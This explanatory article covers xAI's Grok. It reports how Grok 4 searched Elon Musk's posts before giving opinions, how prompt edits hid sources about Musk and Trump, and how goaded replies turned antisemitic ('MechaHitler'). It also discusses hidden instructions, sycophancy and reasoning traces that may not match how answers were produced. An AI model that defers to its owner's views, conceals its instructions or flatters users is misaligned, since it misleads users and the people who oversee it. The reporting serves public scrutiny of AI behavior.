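# Grok 4, Elon Musk's views and xAI's claim to be "maximally truth-seeking"

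## The truth-seeking promise and Musk's vow to fix Grok

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, the newest version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering contested political questions. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, tested Grok 4 and saw it search for Musk's posts on the social network X.

The discovery drew attention because Musk had promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and, weeks earlier, had publicly promised to work on it after it gave an answer he disliked.

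Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and released Grok that November. In March 2025 he merged the company with X, formerly Twitter, which he had bought in 2022. SpaceX, his rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. The company changed its name from xAI to SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

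People can use Grok in its own app, and developers can access the model directly through an API. Its most public role is on X, where a user who doubts a post can tag @grok underneath it and ask "is this accurate?" The chatbot often replies in a public post of under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Anyone, including Musk, who owns X, can therefore read the political answers it posts there. Grok can also draw on what other X users have written, which the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) singled out as the difference between Grok and other chatbots that search the web.

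In April 2023, before Grok existed, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe," and complained that a popular chatbot had a liberal bias (Fortune, 2023). At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, he said that curiosity about the universe makes Grok seek the truth, "even if that truth is sometimes at odds with what is politically correct" (The Star, *Musk launches 'scary smart' AI chatbot*, 2025).

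The promise combines curiosity with a willingness to offend, but the two don't always go together, since a claim can be both offensive and false. The promise also doesn't settle who is right when Grok's sources and Musk disagree, as they did in June 2025.

### Where a company can shape the answers

A company can try to change its chatbot's answers by adjusting the weights, the system prompt or the search tool. The weights are the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Changing them means training the model again.

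The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that xAI places before every conversation. The company can rewrite it within minutes. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how AI systems respond.

Grok uses a search tool to look up web pages and posts on X while preparing an answer. xAI can change the answer by steering what Grok searches for or discards, without changing what the model has learned. Users can follow some of this in the reasoning trace, the steps and searches Grok displays before its answer, though the trace may not show everything that produced the answer.

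Most of what the public knows about changes to Grok concerns its system prompts, because outsiders can read a prompt if xAI publishes it or Grok repeats it, but they can't examine Grok's training as directly.

### Two earlier prompt changes

In February 2025 users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Someone at xAI had added it to the system prompt, and it made Grok discard search results that would have supported naming either man.

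Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its chief engineer, confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture." He said the employee had made the change without asking anyone and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. "Elon was not involved at any point," he wrote in a post quoted by Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. No outsider has confirmed that account. Even by Babuschkin's account, one employee could apply a rule protecting the owner to every user without anyone checking it.

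The second episode came in May. Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk and Trump were promoting at the time and for which there is no evidence. The change made Grok raise the subject but did not fully determine what it concluded. In one reply that Czopek reproduces, to a question about a pitcher's pay, Grok ignored baseball and gave both sides of the "genocide" dispute, including a South African ruling that called the narrative "imagined."

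On May 15 xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. It said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not say who had made it. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### The exchange of June 17, 2025

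On the evening of June 17, a pseudonymous political account on X posted that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed. Another user tagged Grok in a reply and asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016.

Grok answered that "right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly," and cited the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso. It added that left-wing violence was rising, especially during the protests of 2020, but was less lethal and often aimed at property. It also cautioned that reporting may be biased and that definitions of violence vary.

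Musk replied under the post without giving any figures: "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media ..."

When a third user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, it replied that it did not fully. It cited 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths since 2016, against 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths, and attributed the numbers to academic and think-tank research. The whole exchange is in Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025).

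Press accounts differ by a day on when the exchange took place. The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'* dates the user's question to Wednesday morning and Musk's reply to late Tuesday, which puts the reply before the question. Gizmodo dates its screenshot of the exchange to Tuesday, June 17, and Czopek lists a Musk post from the same date. The Independent may have mixed British and American time.

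### Who was right about political violence

Grok was right on the question the user asked. The most direct check is a dataset of 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States between 1994 and July 4, 2025, compiled by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It includes 41 left-wing incidents since 2016. Axios' *Study* (2025), a news report on the same data, gives 152 for the far right. Over roughly the past decade, left-wing attackers killed 13 people and right-wing attackers killed 112, according to CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025). The figures in Grok's follow-up post also show more right-wing than left-wing violence, but they match neither set of numbers, so the post is a poor source for the size of the gap.

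The CSIS brief appeared in September 2025, three months after the exchange. Its headline finding was that left-wing incidents outnumbered right-wing ones in the first half of 2025, for the first time in more than 30 years. CSIS counted five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident, the killing of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband three days before Musk's reply. A question about 2025 alone could fairly have received a different answer, at least on frequency.

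But Amy Cooter of the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism said in *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising*, on The Public's Radio, that "five is a really low case number" from which to infer anything. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* warned that the brief risked feeding false narratives and said far-right extremists remain the much greater threat. CSIS itself called the fall in right-wing attacks "probably temporary."

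The count depends a good deal on definitions. CSIS includes plots that the police stopped and attacks that hurt nobody. It classifies misogynist "incel" violence and belief in the QAnon conspiracy theory as right-wing, and animal-rights violence and black nationalism as left-wing. Sorting these differently would change the totals. Counts of planned attacks also leave out much of what people may have in mind when they ask which side is more violent, such as street fighting at protests.

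The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts only killings, reasoning that murders are hard to miscount. It attributes 363 deaths from 1975 through 2025 to right-wing terrorists and 68 to left-wing ones, a ratio of more than five to one. Without the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, the right-wing total is 195 and the ratio is under three to one.

Cato also leaves out killings that arose from some other dispute, even if the killer held extreme views. In 2010, for example, police pulled over two "sovereign citizens," members of a right-wing anti-government movement, and one of them shot two officers dead. Cato doesn't count either death. Four researchers coded the attackers' ideologies separately and agreed 95.7 percent of the time, so the labels are fairly consistent, but the choice of which deaths to include matters more.

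Other databases are no help in answering the user's question. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 74 attacks and plots in 2025, with 50 people killed. It classifies incidents by specific motives, such as white supremacy or militant anarchism, rather than as left or right. A University of Maryland research consortium's database, which Kane (2026) describes in *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States*, also includes school and workplace attacks and public mass violence that grew out of personal grievances. Its broader total for 2023 through 2025 is 2,976 incidents and 491 deaths, according to HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S.*

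CSIS's figures for the whole of 2025 cover a narrower category, attacks and plots against the government. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2026 that CSIS had counted 20 such incidents, the most since at least 1994, and attributed 10 to the extreme left and eight to the extreme right (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *American Political Violence Highest in Decades*). The left still accounted for more incidents than the right, but by a much smaller margin than in the first half of the year. CSIS had found only one right-wing incident of any kind by July 4, so either most of the eight came later or CSIS reclassified some cases.

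None of this makes Grok's answer "objectively false." A lead of a few incidents in one year cannot close a gap of more than a hundred since 2016, and the gap in deaths is proportionally even wider. The later counts do show that the answer depends on the years in question, and that a Grok answer from June 2025 would need updating now.

### "Divisive facts" and the July prompt

Musk soon spoke of using Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors." On June 21 he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true." The replies that Czopek collected included false claims that secondhand smoke is not real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unknown whether xAI trained Grok on any of them.

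That plan concerned the model's weights, but the change users could see was in the system prompt. On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly," and over the holiday weekend new lines appeared in the published instructions. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, xAI instructed Grok to look for diverse sources representing all parties, but also to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." The next sentence, as Willison quotes it, was "No need to repeat this to the user." xAI also instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated."

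The first of these instructions nearly turns Musk's June 17 complaint into a rule. It is odd guidance for a truth-seeker, because it has Grok distrust certain sources in advance without saying so. The second has a sensible condition, though it leaves Grok to judge what counts as substantiated. Users soon reported a tilt to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that Grok said in one answer that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. He also notes that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes himself.

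### The posts of July 8

On Tuesday, July 8, Grok began posting antisemitic abuse on X. An account called Cindy Steinberg had mocked children who died in a flood in Texas, and Grok wrote of the surname, "every damn time," a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler," after a video-game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. That day xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, and Grok stopped giving text answers on X.

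Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. xAI released Grok 4 the same evening, a launch it had planned before the incident.

On July 12, xAI gave a longer explanation. Its engineers had removed parts of Grok's prompt to see which ones caused the posts, and had traced them to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that together these lines made Grok set aside its core values to engage users, and reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech.

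This fits the goading and partly supports Musk's point about compliance. But Willison noticed that the three lines xAI blamed were not in the prompts it had published on GitHub, so xAI had already broken its May promise of transparency, and nobody outside the company could repeat the tests. The line xAI had hurriedly removed on Tuesday was not among the three. If the company's account is correct, the published instruction about biased media was not the main cause either, and Willison's first guess, that the two published lines were to blame, was wrong.

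The prompt may not fully explain the posts. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that other companies' models do not turn to Nazism after a small prompt edit, which would mean that part of the fault lies in how xAI trained Grok or failed to guard it. That seems right, because the prompt can explain why the posts began that week, but a model with firmer training should have refused to write them.

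### A fix by morning

In another exchange that summer, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation." Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning." Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates," which matches Musk's well-known worry about falling birth rates. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts this anecdote in an interview about a *New York Times* test of thousands of Grok's answers.

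On political violence, Musk could claim to be correcting a factual error, although the counts contradicted him. But no count can show that low birth rates threaten the West more than misinformation does, and on that question Grok's answer changed from one Musk disliked to one he agrees with. This is only one question, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Still, Musk had announced the fix in advance, and his one-night deadline suggests a change to the system prompt rather than new training.

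## How Grok 4 came to search for Musk's opinions, and what xAI changed

xAI released Grok 4 on the evening of Wednesday, July 9, 2025, a day after the "MechaHitler" posts. By Thursday, users on X were posting screenshots in which the new model looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Most press reports credit the find to Jeremy Howard, an Australian data scientist and entrepreneur. Willison, who heard about it from Howard, traces it back to an X user called @micah_erfan.

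### Willison's test

Willison paid for a month of SuperGrok, the subscription that gave access to Grok 4, and got the same behavior on the first try. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict ..." (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). He admits that this is a "gotcha" question, but it forced Grok to pick a side or refuse.

Grok next wrote in its reasoning trace that it has no personal opinions but is "built to seek truth," and that a search might help on a controversial topic. It then ran two searches. The first was for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict." The second, on X, was "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)," which finds only posts from Musk's account that contain at least one of the four words. The searches returned a total of 10 web pages and 19 posts.

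Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence." It wrote that it was checking his views "to see if they guide the answer," and then answered "Israel."

The question had not mentioned Musk, and Grok did not look for anyone else's opinion.

### Other tests, and how often it happened

Howard had asked almost the same question. Grok displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" and consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before answering "Israel," according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering 'Sensitive' Questions*. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) attributes to Howard the widely repeated figure that 54 of these 64 sources concerned Musk. If all 29 posts were Musk's, 25 of the web pages were also about him.

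The news site TechCrunch also asked for Grok's stance on abortion and on US immigration, and each time the trace showed a search for Musk's views. The immigration answer had a section on Grok's "alignment with xAI Founder's views," according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok did not look Musk up when asked for the best type of mango. Grok therefore didn't search for his views on every question. But unlike the other questions, the mango question is harmless and doesn't ask where Grok itself stands, so the result can't show which difference mattered.

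CNBC and AFP each asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. In CNBC's *Grok 4 appears to seek Elon Musk's views when answering controversial questions* (2025), Grok suggested the Republican, Curtis Sliwa, saying that his focus on crime "aligns with concerns frequently raised by Elon Musk." In the test for AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Grok studied the polls, then searched Musk's posts and found that the latest ones didn't mention the race. It still judged the candidates by Musk's views, warning that a $30 minimum wage, proposed by the Democrat Zohran Mamdani, "could conflict with Elon's vision." AFP's result is more troubling than Willison's, because Grok used Musk as the standard even though he had offered no opinion to report.

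AFP found that Grok didn't cite Musk in most cases, and CNBC found many contentious questions on which it didn't appear to look for his views. Neither gave a rate, so we can say only that Grok 4 sometimes searched for his views, including on some of the most divisive questions.

### Did the system prompt mention Musk?

Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and posted the text on GitHub under his username, simonw (2025). Neither that text nor the search tool's instructions, which he asked for separately, mention Musk. A line in the system prompt, like the February rule that protected Musk and Trump, would have been the simplest explanation for the searches.

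The prompt did encourage searches of this general type. It still contained the early-July lines about seeking out all parties and distrusting the media, and it encouraged deep searches of X, including the activity of "specific users/entities." But none of these lines pointed to Musk's account, and searching only his posts does not fit the instruction to seek out all parties.

When Willison changed only "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran three web searches and two X searches, and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. An instruction to check Musk's views on controversial topics would not explain this change, because the topic was just as controversial as before.

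The X user @wasted_alpha reported another run, in which Grok received the original "who do you" question and searched X for its own posts. It found nothing recent, so it searched the web for Grok's past stance on the conflict and then answered "Palestine."

Grok may still have had a hidden instruction. A commenter under Willison's copy of the prompt noted that the copy lacked the specifications for Grok's tools. xAI also blamed the July 8 posts on lines it had never published, so there is precedent for an undisclosed line. Grok told AFP that consulting Musk was not "a default or mandated step," but a chatbot's description of its own programming is weak evidence.

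The extracted prompt is better evidence than that denial. Language models are very good at repeating text they have just been given, and different ways of extracting a prompt generally produce the same text. xAI had also told Grok that it could reveal its instructions to any user who explicitly asked, which suggests the company wasn't trying to hide them. An explicit order to consult Musk therefore looks unlikely.

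### A trained habit or an inference?

Tim Kellogg, principal AI architect at the software company Icertis, told the Associated Press that strange behavior in the past had come from changes to the system prompt, "but this one seems baked into the core of Grok." If he is right, the tendency is in the model's weights. The interview appears in the Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

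Grok 4 might have come to search for Musk's opinions because xAI deliberately rewarded answers that agreed with him during training, or because the model learned the link by accident from the many texts that mention Grok, xAI and Musk together. TechCrunch suggested that Grok 4 "may be designed" to consider its founder's politics. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* also describes the model as designed to weigh posts by X users, including Musk. But xAI had not disclosed its training methods, so outsiders could only judge the design by Grok's behavior.

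Willison proposed that Grok often searches for Musk's views when a user asks for its opinion because it can identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, gave the Associated Press a similar explanation, suggesting that a model with no opinions of its own interprets "Who do you support?" as "Who does xAI leadership support?"

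This explanation fits the tests best. If the word "you" leads Grok to search for its owner's views, removing the word should change the search, and it did. The explanation also fits the "Palestine" run, where Grok took "you" to mean its own earlier statements. A trace quoted by Engadget contains the inference almost word for word: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

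Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. In Willison's run, Grok gave Musk's influence as its reason for the search and didn't mention who owns xAI. Grok also checked Musk's latest posts when AFP asked "Should we colonize Mars?", without asking for Grok's own view. Musk is the best-known advocate of settling Mars, so a good answer might well mention him, but Grok gave Musk's opinion as its main response.

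The inference could also reflect a trained habit, because the model's weights produce it. Many chatbots can name the company that made them and its chief executive, but that doesn't explain why Grok treated the chief executive's opinion as a substitute for its own. If the prompt didn't cause this, training must have. Willison's account describes what happened within a conversation and doesn't establish whether anyone at xAI wanted a model that defers to Musk. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended." That seems likelier, given how erratic the behavior was, but the records that could settle the question are inside the company.

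Each comparison of wordings is also based on only one or two runs, so chance may explain part of the difference between "who do you" and "who should one." Nobody outside xAI could inspect the training data either, which is one reason Edwards (2025), in *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, calls it frustrating to look for the cause from outside. A convincing test would have repeated each wording many times, with the search tool on and off.

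The traces can't show whether Musk's posts changed the answer, because a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its answer. Willison reports no search for Musk in his "who should one" run, yet the table's column of supposedly balanced conclusions leaned toward Israel in all four rows. So Grok might have answered "Israel" in his first test without reading any of Musk's posts.

### xAI's response

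xAI did not immediately answer questions from CNBC, AFP or the Associated Press. Its first response came by July 13, as a developer's comment inside an updated system prompt. According to The Decoder, the comment said that Grok should not automatically form preferences on subjective questions from its developers' public statements, Musk's in particular. Doing so was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI," and "a fix to the underlying model is in the works."

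xAI's promise to fix the model is the strongest public evidence that the cause was at least partly in its weights. If a line in the prompt had been responsible, xAI could have just deleted it.

On July 15, xAI gave its explanation in a post on X (quoted in Willison, 2025). When Grok 4 is asked "What do you think?", xAI wrote, "the model reasons that as an AI it doesn't have an opinion." According to the post, the model knows it is Grok 4 by xAI, so it searches for what the company or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company."

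xAI's explanation is convenient for the company because it makes the searches an accident, but Willison and Ringer had proposed something close to it, based on their own tests, before xAI said anything. It doesn't explain why a model without opinions would align itself with its maker.

xAI said it had "tweaked the prompts" and shared the details on GitHub. In the most relevant new line, it told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. The ban on relying on past Grok covers the "Palestine" run as well as the searches for Musk. The July 15 statement promised "further adjustments as needed" but did not mention the model fix.

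### The surname fault

The same statement described a second fault. If a user asked "What is your surname?", Grok searched the internet because it has no surname, and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler." The new model was describing itself using jokes and news about the older model's outburst a few days before.

In both cases, a user asks Grok about itself, Grok has no answer of its own, and it takes one from its search results. For political opinions it found Musk's posts, and for its surname it found a meme. This shared mechanism makes an accident more plausible in both cases, because xAI had no reason to train Grok to take its name from the scandal the company had just apologized for.

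xAI fixed the surname fault in a separate prompt file. For questions about Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences," it instructed Grok that outside sources "cannot be trusted," and that it should rely on its own knowledge and values and avoid searching. The company later added "even when asked."

Since the rule covers preferences, it should also stop the search when Grok is asked a question like Willison's. But press reports on Grok's behavior are outside sources too, so a user who wants Grok to look up what journalists have found about it may get only Grok's own account.

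### What a change to the prompt can and cannot repair

If Grok follows the new line, the searches stop for everyone who uses that version of the app. Adding the line was a sensible first response to a fault that the press was covering.

But Grok doesn't follow its prompt reliably, and it searched only for Musk's views even though it already had an instruction to represent all parties. The prompts in xAI's repository are for the Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. Developers who use the API write their own instructions, so the new line may not have reached their products. They were also less likely to notice the problem because, as Willison noted at launch, they couldn't see Grok 4's reasoning.

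The line also doesn't change the model's weights. If training biased Grok toward Musk's views, its "independent analysis" could reproduce them without a search. Users discovered the behavior only because they could see the searches, so a patch that stops the searches without removing the bias would make the problem harder to detect.

xAI does not appear to have announced that it completed the model fix. There also seems to be no well-documented case of the Musk searches recurring after July 15. That is mildly reassuring, though people may simply have stopped looking once the story faded.

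A copy of the prompt for Grok 4.2, dated February 17, 2026, still includes a rule against looking up or relying on the opinions of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI may have kept the rule because newer models still had the tendency, or because it was an easy precaution.

The February wording is narrower in one respect. It applies when a user asks for a personal opinion on a contentious political topic "that does not require search," so it doesn't clearly forbid consulting Musk's posts when a question does require a search. The same prompt also instructs Grok to present different perspectives, without favoring any, on questions of value it can't answer itself. Grok then has less reason to adopt someone else's opinion, because it doesn't have to give one.

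### The missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card or model card, the document in which companies usually describe how they tested a major new model and what risks they found. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had committed to being open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments.

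Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and cited the searches for Musk's views as a behavior xAI had not documented. Competitors have an interest in such criticism, and Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their cards. A card might not have disclosed the searches anyway, since xAI couldn't have reported them if it hadn't noticed them before launch.

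xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was last updated on August 20, six weeks after the launch. Its introduction names two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. A chatbot that defers to its owner doesn't fit either very well, since nobody is misusing it and it hasn't escaped anyone's control. The company later widened its scope, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on "Epistemic Bias" and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

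### Gaps in the published prompts

After the "white genocide" episode in May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a press report from the time, found that few other major AI companies published theirs. Without the published prompts, outsiders would have known much less about the July changes.

But the company updated the repository by hand, and it was already incomplete by July. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), Willison urged xAI to publish every new prompt automatically. He also relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the version for subscribers paying $300 a month, refused to show its prompt. Babuschkin had earlier written that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. Willison later acknowledged that the refusal may have been a display error.

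In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated the prompt repository on November 18, 2025, although it had updated other projects there in September. The company had continued to release models, including the one described in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated August 12. For prompts after November 2025, outsiders have to rely on those that users extract, like the February copy.

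Those copies may be incomplete too. In October 2026, researchers from Convovo and Cornell University reported that some Grok queries contained instructions that users couldn't see, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). Companies add text to queries for many routine reasons, so hidden instructions may not be political. But they make it harder to conclude from a published or extracted prompt that Grok had no instruction about Musk.

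## What later tests show about Grok's leanings

A published prompt shows what xAI asked of Grok, but not how Grok answered. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have put fixed sets of political questions to Grok and its competitors. Their results seem to conflict. Grok moved right in one test and came out left of center in several others, and in October 2026 it picked Republicans almost every time it picked a major-party candidate. Much of the conflict comes from differences in setup, because Grok behaves differently depending on whether it has xAI's instructions or a search tool.

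### Old prompts, same questions

The *New York Times* published its test in September 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had previously used. The reporters examined thousands of answers, according to WBUR, so chance affects these results less than it did the single runs of July.

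This design keeps the questions fixed and changes only the system prompt, so any consistent difference between two sets of answers must come from the prompt, provided the underlying model is the same each time. Grok's old posts on X couldn't have isolated the prompt's effect, because xAI released a new model on July 9 and users in May and July were asking about different things in different words.

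One question, which had annoyed Musk in June, was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics." With the July 6 prompt, which contained the new lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents." On this question, the new instructions moved Grok to Musk's position, which the CSIS figures contradict.

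Overall, more than half the answers had moved right by July 11, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the *Times* article quoted by FlowingData, a blog about statistics and charts.

heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers swung well to the left after xAI's first fix for the "MechaHitler" fault, then back again within days. Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders when given the July 8 prompt. With the July 11 prompt, in which xAI told it not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, it called the idea of infinite genders "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

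So xAI could change Grok's politics in days without retraining it, but it couldn't control the direction of the change very well. It pushed a third of the answers to the left, which would be surprising if the goal was to make Grok agree with Musk.

The *Times* also tested Grok without these instructions, as xAI sells it to businesses, and got much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public Grok was a deliberate editorial choice. The comparison suggests that the prompt caused the slant, but it can't show what xAI intended with each line. The replay may also be incomplete, since xAI's published prompts didn't include the three lines it blamed for the July 8 posts.

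### Grok without xAI's instructions

Being as neutral as ChatGPT may not mean much, because Americans of both parties see the answers of OpenAI's models as left-leaning. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford found this after putting 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Participants compared pairs of answers without seeing the models' names (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The researchers collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

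On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the second strongest in xAI's. Participants rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

Those results date from May 2025, before Grok 4 and the July prompts. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the team repeated the exercise with the major models released by late summer, and this time Grok ranked as the most left-slanted of all. The *Times* was documenting Grok's move to the right in the same season.

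Both results can be correct. The researchers used their own system prompt for every model, mainly to set the length and reading level of the answers, so their participants were judging something closer to the business version of Grok than to the chatbot on X.

The study measures how fair answers seem to the public, and people can see a correct answer as slanted. Hall acknowledges this weakness, which matters less for questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the policy.

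In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested six newer models with the same questions and the researchers' system prompt, but cut the answers to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The share was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arya comes from the right-wing social network Gab, which says it built the model on conservative principles.

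Grok also gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. By the *Post*'s count, it was further right than most of its competitors but still left of center. The gaps between models can be small. If the test had 30 questions, which would fit the percentages, Grok gave 12 wholly left-leaning answers and Claude gave 13.

The *Post* repeated each question five times and found the shares fairly stable, so chance is a smaller concern than the 30-word limit. A model that would normally explain both sides may give only one in such a short answer. But the limit doesn't force a model to choose, since Gemini fit both sides into 93 percent of its answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

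Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights. The Decoder notes that this matches Musk's public stance exactly and suspects that someone intervened on that topic. That is possible, but the stance is also common among conservatives, and if a model gives some right-leaning answers, some of them will match Musk's views without any intervention.

An average can also hide the individual answers behind it. For *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models, asked four models to say in one sentence, without hedging, whether they agreed or disagreed with each of 2,500 political statements. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). Grok 4 averaged 0.655, almost the same as Claude Opus 4 (0.646), while Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.718) and GPT-4.1 (0.745) were further left.

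Yet 68 percent of Grok's answers were near one end of the scale or the other, the highest share of the four, and only 2 percent were in the middle. It strongly agreed both that free-market capitalism is the best way to lift people out of poverty and that the national minimum wage should rise to $15. A model that answers this way can give people many startling right-wing answers to screenshot even though its average is on the left.

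### Nearly 500 races and one name

The most lopsided result came just before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in races for Congress and governor. It told the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Convovo ran the test through the API and let both models search the web.

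Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent of midterm races and GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent. The two agreed in fewer than one race in ten. Each model usually picked the candidate from the party it favored overall, even in districts that leaned heavily the other way. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

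Both percentages leave out refusals and picks from outside the two main parties. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, analyzes Convovo's published data for the 479 races in the main sample. The researchers asked about each race three times, which makes 1,437 answers per model. Grok refused 375 times and named a major-party candidate 1,038 times, 952 of them Republicans. GPT refused 313 times and named a major-party candidate 1,111 times, 1,082 of them Democrats. Grok therefore recommended a Republican in 66 percent of all its answers, and GPT recommended a Democrat in 75 percent. The split is still very large, but each model refused to pick a candidate more than a fifth of the time.

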